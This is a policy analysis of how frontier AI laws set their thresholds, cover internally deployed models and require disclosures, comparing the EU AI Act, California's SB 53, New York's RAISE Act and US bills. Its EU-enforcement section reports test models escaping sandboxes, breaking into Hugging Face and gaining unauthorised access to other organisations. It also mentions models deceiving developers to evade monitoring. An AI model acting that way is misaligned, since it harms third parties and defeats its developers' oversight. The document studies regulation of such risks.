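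The 10^25 threshold has drawn criticism. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the text as amended in July, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still has 10^25.

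Raising the threshold would spare some companies a risk assessment. It would also normally restore the documentation exemption for any freely licensed model between the old figure and the new one, so negotiations over the threshold also affect which open models are exempt.

### What a trigger at 10^26 would miss

California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, which now looks too high to cover many leading models. In December Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, said on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that people often overestimate how much computing power the company's models use, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

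This can easily happen. A model that uses 200 billion weights for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly five times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. The disclosure also includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, so a law could not cover these models merely by counting the later stages.

A 10^26 trigger might still catch Anthropic's very best models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish's wording is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than that. Nesov suspected that the models below the threshold were several versions of Claude Opus. Even if he is right, a company could release a series of highly capable models and have to report only the largest ones.

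McCandlish's statement covers most of the models together, and outsiders can't supply a figure for any single one because they can't see how many weights a closed model has or how much data it trained on. With an open-weight model, they can see the number of weights but often not the amount of data. A compute threshold therefore relies on the developer's own count, and if outside estimates are routinely too high, a regulator can't safely use them to challenge a company that reports a low number. The EU asks developers for their estimate and the method behind it, so an inspector at least has something to compare with the company's records.

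Lowering the computing-power threshold would catch more frontier models, along with many weaker ones. Legislators could instead attach some duties to the developer, so that once one of its models exceeded the threshold, the duties would apply to all its models of similar ability, however little computing power each had used. That would cover efficient models from a company that also has a large one, but not those from a newcomer.

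### Users, revenue and capability

| Trigger | When the figure is known | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Capable models that train efficiently |
| Users | After release | Unreleased models and downloaded copies |
| Revenue | At the end of the financial year | Well-funded developers with few sales |
| Capability | After testing | Disputes over what the tests measure |

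Counting users makes sense when the concern is how many people an error or bias could affect. The AI Act presumes that a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU has wide reach, which is one factor in deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. But developers can count only the customers of their own interface, not the people who run downloaded copies, so a duty that began at a million users would fall mostly on closed developers even if its wording applied to all developers. It would also miss a dangerous model with only a few vetted users.

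Revenue is a better guide to whether a developer can afford the duty. SB 53 reserves its heavier requirements for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies. Including affiliates is important for open-weight developers such as Meta and Alibaba, which earn their money from other products. A laboratory funded by investors could still train a very powerful model and fall below any revenue threshold.

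Capability comes closest to what most of these laws are meant to control, but it is also the hardest to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale shows how much better one model is than another, because every measure tracks something related to capability rather than capability itself. A legal trigger doesn't need such a scale, because it only has to determine which side of a line each model falls on.

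A capability threshold is difficult to apply to models that score near it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on an index that combines many tests, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. If a statute set its threshold at 155, regulators could not tell from the score whether the model was covered.

Tests for specific dangers avoid the need for an overall score. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices simulate the key steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. This test measures something much closer to the harm a legislator wants to prevent, but it is slow and expensive, and a developer that runs it itself has a reason not to test thoroughly.

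A middle option is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on their progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its model far more useful, or more dangerous, without changing its pretraining loss.

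No single measure is good enough. Compute works best as an early filter, since a developer can estimate it before training, and capability should then decide the cases the filter gets wrong. The AI Act has this structure, with a presumption that developers can challenge and a power to add smaller models. The capability step is underdeveloped, though. An internal note put the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised" for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

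### Models that only look open

Developers often call a model "open-source" when it would not qualify. Meta used the term for Llama for years, despite the restrictions in its licence. The label has no legal effect under the AI Act, but developers make the first judgement about whether they are exempt. A developer that wrongly decides it is exempt will have prepared no documentation, and the AI Office may not notice until it asks for some. A short public notice linking to the licence, the weights and the usage information would make false claims easier to catch, because anyone could check these against the conditions for the exemption.

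The Commission allows a developer to sell a more advanced version alongside an open model. It also treats any further training by that developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could therefore publish a basic model, train it further, sell the stronger version only through an interface, and claim that one exemption covers both. Regulators should reject that claim because the stronger version's weights are not public, but the guidelines do not address the case directly. A statute could settle the question by exempting only versions whose weights the developer has published.

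The largest gap arises when a different company does the further training. A free licence must allow people to modify the model and sell the result under closed terms. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V3.1 that would be about 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. A business could adapt the model, keep the new weights secret and sell access to this closed version through an interface. Neither company would have to produce technical documentation, DeepSeek because its model is open and the business because its training used too little computing power.

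## Covering models that are never released

Most of the duties described so far begin when a developer supplies a model to somebody else. A developer may instead keep a model for its own work, either permanently or until launch. Researchers call this internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

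Every model is closed before release. Until DeepSeek or Meta publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check it no better than they can check an unreleased Claude model. A duty that covers internal use therefore applies equally to open and closed developers, although it matters most for those that keep models internal for a long time.

Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company may let such a model read and change its private code and start training runs. Customers and independent researchers can't notice or report problems because they don't have access to the model.

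### What a release trigger misses

Product-safety law is written for companies that finish a product, check it and then sell it. Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws have inherited this sequence and that internal use doesn't follow it. A model used to help write its successor is both in daily use at the company and part of a research project, so the company can describe it as either.

The model may also change between assessments. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to report, no new assessment is due.

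Even a regulator with strong powers may not know which companies it can use them on. It can demand records only from a company that the law covers, but the company itself holds the evidence that it is covered, such as how much computing power it used in training.

| Law | Does it reach internal use? | What officials receive | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Disputed | A general safety framework and incident reports; a detailed model report only at release | Exemption for research and testing |
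| California's SB 53 | Yes | Summaries of risk from internal use | Nobody verifies the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Similar summaries, plus a register of developers | Nobody verifies the summaries |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | In principle | Code, data and weights on request | Its main sanction applies only to release |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | No | Nothing | Excludes services not offered to the public |

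The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they set their own limits for acceptable risk and decide when a model has changed enough to need reassessment.

The federal bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand far more than either state can. However, it enforces these demands by banning developers from deploying a model unless they comply, and it defines deployment as releasing the model outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could therefore break the rules for years with a purely internal model without triggering the ban.

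### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer is therefore covered whether or not it releases the model. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

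The law concerns catastrophic risk, which, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, can arise from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. The risk must be that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and one that escapes its developer's control.

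Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, follow it and review it every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the framework must cover governance, cybersecurity and the risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting round the company's own oversight. The developer must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively".

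Developers must also publish a transparency report before making a new frontier model available to third parties (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). This duty applies to smaller frontier developers too. It would probably cover a model that a company shares with a few partners for their own work, as Anthropic does under Project Glasswing. It doesn't cover sharing a model mainly so that outsiders can evaluate it or help develop it. This exemption is sensible because a developer should not have to publish a report before asking for an outside test.

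For purely internal use, the main duty is to submit a confidential summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers send it to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, according to the state Legislature's analysis. The office gets only the summary, without test data, so it can't tell whether the developer has described its results fairly.

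Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even without injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, the incident might not be reportable.

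SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a problem while doing other work might not qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protections in the expert report that preceded the law. These protections matter more for internal models because employees may be the only people who see a problem.

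A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the heavier duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The criticism is fair, but SB 53 does make companies put their account of internal risk in writing. If an incident or a whistleblower later contradicts that account, the state can act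 on the discrepancy.

### New York and China

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The version lawmakers passed in June would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that ban and adopts most of SB 53's wording, including the summaries of internal risk and the undefined phrase about extensive internal use. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

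New York's law is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. Officials can see from the registrations which companies to question, but not which models those companies run. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

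Kwon and Casper also identify weaknesses in the RAISE Act. It doesn't protect whistleblowers, and it applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company that does all its work elsewhere could keep an internal model outside the Act's scope.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, take the opposite approach. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China, though other Chinese laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data, can still apply to them. The exclusion suits the measures' purpose, which is mainly to regulate what public services generate. But if a country copied the measures to control catastrophic risk, they would not cover a laboratory's most capable model while the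 laboratory used it only internally.

### The EU's first test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other computers, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

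The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August and used them within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first demands for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs in August or October.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the two companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run models in environments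 the models can't escape.

Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

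The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably escapes the Act's reporting rules for this reason. The duties on models with systemic risk also begin only when a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was a research model it never released.

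The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The agents did reach real systems, but an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

The wording of the Act favours OpenAI on the unreleased model, so the Commission would do better to build its case on GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the breach. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter also argue that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

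### When testing becomes use

A company that relies on an unreleased model for daily work has a weaker claim to the exemption than one that is only testing its model. Pistillo first points out that the Act counts a company's "own use" of an AI system, a finished tool built around a model, as putting it into service. According to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages at the start of an EU law), a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A coding assistant that staff use throughout the company could meet this description.

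The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided the processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exclusion would probably cover a model that sorts the company's files, but it seems less likely to cover one that writes the code for the company's next commercial model.

A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets it by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats small, controlled laboratory work differently from research aimed at a product. On that reading, a company could train a deliberately deceptive model to study deception and remain exempt, but would lose the exemption if it used a model to speed up the training of its next product. The boundary isn't firm, because a general scientific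 finding may later improve a product. Pistillo also considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use.

Other legislatures can avoid most of this dispute by naming internal use in the law, as California and New York did.

### Disclosing how AI builds new models

Among internal uses of AI, many safety researchers worry most about developing more capable AI, because progress could outrun human oversight. The EU's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the framework would give the federal government a closer view of this work and came as a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relations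 with developers.

This would go beyond what SB 53 requires. A company can tell California that it sees little catastrophic risk from an internal model without explaining how much of the company's research the model does. Outsiders can't work out that share from a released model either, even with the weights.

Regulators would learn little from a single percentage. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's code, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the code people planned or reviewed. Regulators would learn more from a list of the tasks a company has handed over to AI, the systems each model can change and the decisions that still need a person's approval. Companies should give regulators this list in confidence, because it would reveal valuable research methods.

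### Models withheld for safety

A developer may keep a model private because it is dangerous. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and offered access to selected organisations. These included the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If duties began before release, a company that held back a model would have to pay for assessments and reports without earning much from it. Some companies might decide to sell the model, since they would bear these costs either way.

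A duty that begins only at release rewards a company for keeping its most capable model internal, whatever the reason. Keeping a model from customers also doesn't limit what it might do in the company's own systems; the research model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers.

The danger of discouraging research is more serious. Kwon and Casper warn that broad rules could burden legitimate experiments. Safety researchers, for example, sometimes build badly behaved models on purpose. If an alarming test result triggered heavy duties, companies would also have a reason not to run the test. Heavy penalties for incidents might discourage companies from looking for or talking about them. This matters because, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance observes, almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI, although Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself.

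Lawmakers can reduce these effects by asking companies for reports before release without making them get permission to continue. They can also exempt small experiments in isolated environments. Kwon and Casper suggest protecting companies from liability when they disclose problems in good faith, but acknowledge that voluntary incentives mostly attract companies already willing to share, so a basic reporting duty would still be necessary.

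### Choosing when duties begin

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Would it have covered the model behind the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Large models from the beginning, including those still in testing | Capable models below the size threshold | Yes, if the model was large enough |
| First internal use | Models that do real work for the company | Models still in testing | Probably not |
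| Capability result | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that nobody tested | Only if an earlier test had revealed the danger |

The start of training is the easiest date to identify. Illinois's legislation names development as a trigger, although its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Huxiu also reports that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications by the models during tests in May and let training continue. A duty to record and report such behaviour during training could have alerted officials about two months before the breach. But nobody knows at the start of training what the model will be able to do, so a full risk assessment then would be mostly guesswork.

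First internal use is closer to the risk, but it may not have a clear date. A few engineers try the model, other teams adopt it, and eventually the company depends on it. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at whether the company relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria describe the danger well, but regulators would need the company's records to apply them. Regulators could instead set a threshold for the total computing power spent running the model. This would be harder to evade, but it could cover a harmless model that translates millions of documents and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

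A test result showing what a model can do is the best reason to require stronger precautions, provided the law also requires the test. If testing is voluntary, a company can avoid those precautions by not testing. Even compulsory tests need repeating, because further training or a new tool can make earlier results obsolete.

The triggers work best in combination. A developer could send a short notice and begin keeping incident records when it starts training a large model. It would assess the risks before staff relied on the model or the model could change important systems, and strengthen its safeguards if tests revealed dangerous abilities. These duties would also apply to open-weight developers until they published the weights. A company that decided against release would keep its existing duties but would not take on new ones for being cautious.

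## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

Once a legislature has decided which developers to cover, it has to decide what they must disclose and to whom. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) is a useful example because it deals almost entirely with these questions. The bill, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to write disclosure rules for the most important models. "Fully open-source" models would be exempt from all the rules, whereas the EU still requires open developers to have a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

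Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill on 26 March 2026. Beyer told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), that they didn't want companies to give away their "secret sauce" but wanted some insight into how companies train and test models. A second Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick, signed on in early April. LegiScan's record of the bill (2026) lists no action since it was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day it was introduced. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

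The idea has newer support in the Senate, where a bipartisan group of four senators introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act in September. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported that the bill would also rely on the FTC for enforcement.

### Four ways to be covered

H.R. 8094 would cover anyone who provides the use of a foundation model, or services from one, if the model meets any of four conditions:

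- It performs very well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, the economy, consumers, civil rights or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
- It has more than 10 million users a month, including users of other companies' products built on it.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

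The user count would cover the popular chatbots, even those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A highly capable model that was trained efficiently and has few customers would be covered only under the capability condition, which specifies no test or score, so its developer would have to guess whether it qualifies. The FTC would have to give a company 14 days' notice that it is covered before taking enforcement action, but by then the company might have gone months without publishing anything.

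The bill lets the FTC update the thresholds, but the provision for the capability condition has a drafting error. It allows the agency to change the number of "monthly output instances", and the condition contains no such number. The phrase is probably left over from an earlier version. Congress could instead let the agency specify which tests count and what results would bring a model within the law.

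Because the conditions apply to whoever provides a model, they could also cover a cloud company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model and may know nothing about its training data. The bill lets a business that builds on another covered model link to the original developer's disclosures and describe only its own significant changes, but this works only if the original developer has complied. If an overseas developer ignored the FTC, an American host might be unable to give the required information.

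### What "fully open-source" means

The bill defines "senior" and "minor" but not "fully open-source", so it is unclear whether an open-weight model with secret training data, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, would qualify. It would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the developer has not adequately described the data, but it would meet the EU's test, because anyone may freely use and modify the weights.

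The stricter reading fits the text better. If publishing the weights were enough for an exemption, the word "fully" would add nothing, and the condition about 10 million downloads would apply only to models with restrictive licences. The FTC could adopt the stricter reading in its rules, but since 2024 US courts have not deferred to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, so a developer could challenge it. A sentence in the bill requiring public weights, code and a full account of the training data for an exemption would remove the doubt.

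Even with a good definition, the exemption is too broad. People can inspect a fully open-source model's data and design, but they can't see which dangerous abilities the developer tested for or whether a company hosting the model keeps their conversations. The bill treats data collection during use as something the public should know about, yet it exempts every fully open-source model, including one that millions of people use through a website. Limiting the exemption to information the developer has already published would avoid this.

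### Eight kinds of information

H.R. 8094 lists eight kinds of information that the FTC's rules must cover. A company could comply by publishing the information in a system card, the report that developers typically release alongside a new model. The table compares the list with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a closed model. OpenAI published the card in August 2025, seven months before the bill, and has released newer models since. The card shows what a leading developer disclosed without a federal law requiring it.

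| What the bill requires | GPT-5 system card | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data, how the developer collected them, and what it collects and keeps from users | Names three broad kinds of source; doesn't cover how long user data is kept | In part |
| Size and composition of the data | Nothing | Left out |
| Data governance procedures | Mentions filters for personal information and harmful content | In part |
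| Purposes, limitations, risks, version history, knowledge cutoff and incident procedures | Detailed on risks; no record of changes after release | In part |
| Languages | Test scores in more than a dozen languages | Meets |
| Efforts to follow the federal AI Risk Management Framework, a similar standard or a published model specification | Describes intended behaviour and safeguards; no comparison with the federal framework | In part |
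| Test results and precautions on 12 sensitive subjects | Detailed on health, biological weapons and cybersecurity; little on lending, housing or hiring | In part |
| Computing power for training and operation | Nothing | Left out |

The card is strongest on safety testing and weakest on what went into the model. The 2025 transparency scores for large closed developers show the same pattern. If the bill became law, OpenAI would have to add most to the sections on data and computing power. Customers can also learn least about these subjects by using the model.

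The bill's list omits some important information. A developer would have to report scores on public tests but not whether the test questions were in the training data, so it could comply while publishing a score that reflects memorisation. It would have to describe its procedures for handling incidents, but not any incident that had occurred. The list also leaves out how much of a developer's research is done by AI, the subject of the October proposal that DiMolfetta reported.

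### Public pages and confidential files

Under the bill, a developer would post some of the information on its own website in a form that consumers can understand. The FTC would post substantially similar information on a central website in a format that software can read. Other information would go only to the FTC, including sensitive or personal data and anything that would compromise the model's cybersecurity.

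The text requires the FTC to cover all eight items in its rules and to make "certain information" public, but it doesn't specify which items must be public. The law firm Alston & Bird nevertheless describes all eight as public disclosures. One set of commissioners could publish nearly everything, and the next could move much of it into confidential files at the annual review. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told Bloomberg Government that companies might be wary of the agency's rulemaking as it faces criticism for politicisation. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying in the statute which facts must always be public.

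Developers could redact information to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. They would have to identify each redaction and briefly justify it. Strangely, the same rule applies to documents that go only to the FTC. A company could remove a description of a security weakness from a confidential submission, even though confidential submissions exist so that the agency can read that kind of information. The bill also doesn't require the company to keep the unredacted version, which California's SB 53 requires for five years.

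### Trade secrets

Commercial secrecy is not a ground for redaction under H.R. 8094, but existing law protects secrets once the FTC has them. The FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. If a company marks a document confidential and the FTC disagrees, the agency must give ten days' notice before releasing it. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request documents, and a federal employee who discloses one without legal authority commits a crime. Because the FTC would enforce the bill with its usual powers and duties under the FTC Act, these protections should apply to information that developers submit.

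They wouldn't help a developer ordered to publish a secret on its own website. The ground for complying with federal law probably wouldn't help either, because federal trade secret law lets owners sue people who take their secrets but doesn't require owners to keep them secret. A developer might instead argue that forced publication takes its property without compensation. That argument succeeded in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients of each cigarette brand public.

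The FTC could avoid the conflict by treating trade secrets as "sensitive" information and keeping them in its own files. But the bill doesn't define "sensitive" either, and a broad definition would let companies withhold almost everything about their training data. A better rule would let developers remove trade secrets from the public version but never from the FTC's copy. It would also name a few facts that a company can't treat as secret, such as the main kinds of data it used and whether it trains on customers' conversations.

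### Enforcing the rules

A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. According to Alston & Bird, this creates no new penalties. A company that knowingly breaks such a rule already faces a civil penalty of about $53,000 per violation at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing failure counts separately. One missing disclosure could therefore cost about $19 million over a year, which is much more than California's $1 million maximum for a single violation but still small for the largest developers.

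The FTC would have one year to write the rules, which would take effect 90 days later. Small businesses and companies less than a year old would get a three-month grace period and help from a technical adviser. The bill would also extend the FTC's authority to non-profit organisations, which it usually can't regulate, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by operating as a charity.

Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. The bill gives private parties no new right to sue, but an author who found their work in a list of sources could use the list in a copyright case. Developers would then have to pay to defend even lawful uses. The current lack of disclosure instead disadvantages authors, who can't tell whether they have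 a case.

### The EU's form has no public column

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice has tick-boxes beside each entry to show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream businesses. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers agree to give downstream businesses their share without waiting for a request. Officials must request theirs, state the legal basis and ask only for what is strictly necessary. The form has no tick-box for the public, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing the information.

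The form also requires more precise information for some recipients than for others. The AI Office can get the amount of training computation to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations. National authorities can get only the order of magnitude, and downstream businesses don't get this information. The AI Office also gets the number of weights to two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream businesses get a range.

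Exact figures let an official check whether a developer's numbers are consistent. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data should need about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If its developer reported 5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold for systemic risk, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why. A national authority with only ranges and rounded figures might miss the discrepancy. The check is less reliable for the many large models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, because the form records only the total. Adding a line to the form for the number of weights used per token would fix this.

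The EU form has no entry for evaluation results or incidents. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a developer's documentation to include evaluation results, so a developer could complete the form and still not comply with the law. The code covers testing and incidents in a separate chapter that applies only to models with systemic risk. H.R. 8094 would put test results on its main list for every covered model, but it would require far less detail about how the developer trained the model than the EU form, which covers the reasons for the main design choices, the energy used and the methods for removing illegal material from the data.

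### Choosing a reader for each item

A legislature could combine the two approaches by giving each reader a different level of detail. The table shows one way to do this. "Auditor" means an outside body that examines the developer using stated questions and keeps what it sees confidential.

| Information | Public | Regulator only | Auditor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Main sources, collection dates, use of customer data | Quantities, licences and filtering methods | Searches of the data itself |
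| Compute | A broad range | Exact figure and method of calculation | Hardware and training logs |
| Evaluation methods | Procedure, model version, number of attempts and scores | Detailed results on dangerous abilities | Unpublished questions and full transcripts |
| Incidents | A summary once publication is safe | A prompt, detailed report | Logs and internal messages |
| Model changes | A dated log | Changes that weaken safeguards | Comparisons of old and new versions |

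The case for some public disclosure is strongest for training data, because many of the people with an interest in it have no relationship with the developer, including authors, website owners and people whose personal details appear in the data. The proposed CLEAR Act would require developers to submit notices listing the copyrighted works in their training data, and the notices would go into a public database, according to PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026). A complete list would help authors most, but it would also help competitors assemble the same data.

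The proposed TRAIN Act is narrower. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), it would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had used their works. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* explains that if the developer didn't comply, a court would presume it had used the works unless it proved otherwise. This would give the information to the person who needs it without exposing the whole dataset. But copyright owners have to suspect a particular developer first, so they would still need a public summary of that developer's sources.

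An auditor could search the training data for the questions in each major test and publish only whether they appear. The duty to allow this search should apply to closed developers and to open-weight developers who keep their data secret.

Developers should disclose the exact amount of computation used to train a model mainly to regulators, who need it to apply legal thresholds. The public would learn little more from an exact figure than from a rough one, but competitors could combine it with the model's number of weights to estimate how much data the model was trained on. Publishing a range would still let researchers track how quickly the industry is growing.

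Developers need to publish their evaluation methods so that readers can interpret the scores. If a developer reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, readers need to know how many requests the developer tried, who wrote them and whether anyone tried to get round the safeguards. The questions should stay private so that they don't end up in later models' training data. Detailed results on biological weapons could show an attacker where the model is most useful, so they should go only to officials who can act on them.

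Incidents should go to a regulator quickly and to the public later. Steptoe describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would give developers of designated models seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Immediate publication could reveal a weakness before the developer had fixed it, and might make staff reluctant to write down what went wrong. But if incidents stayed secret permanently, the public would have to depend on the company's goodwill. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. A fixed deadline for a public summary, with extensions only when the regulator agrees, would meet both concerns.

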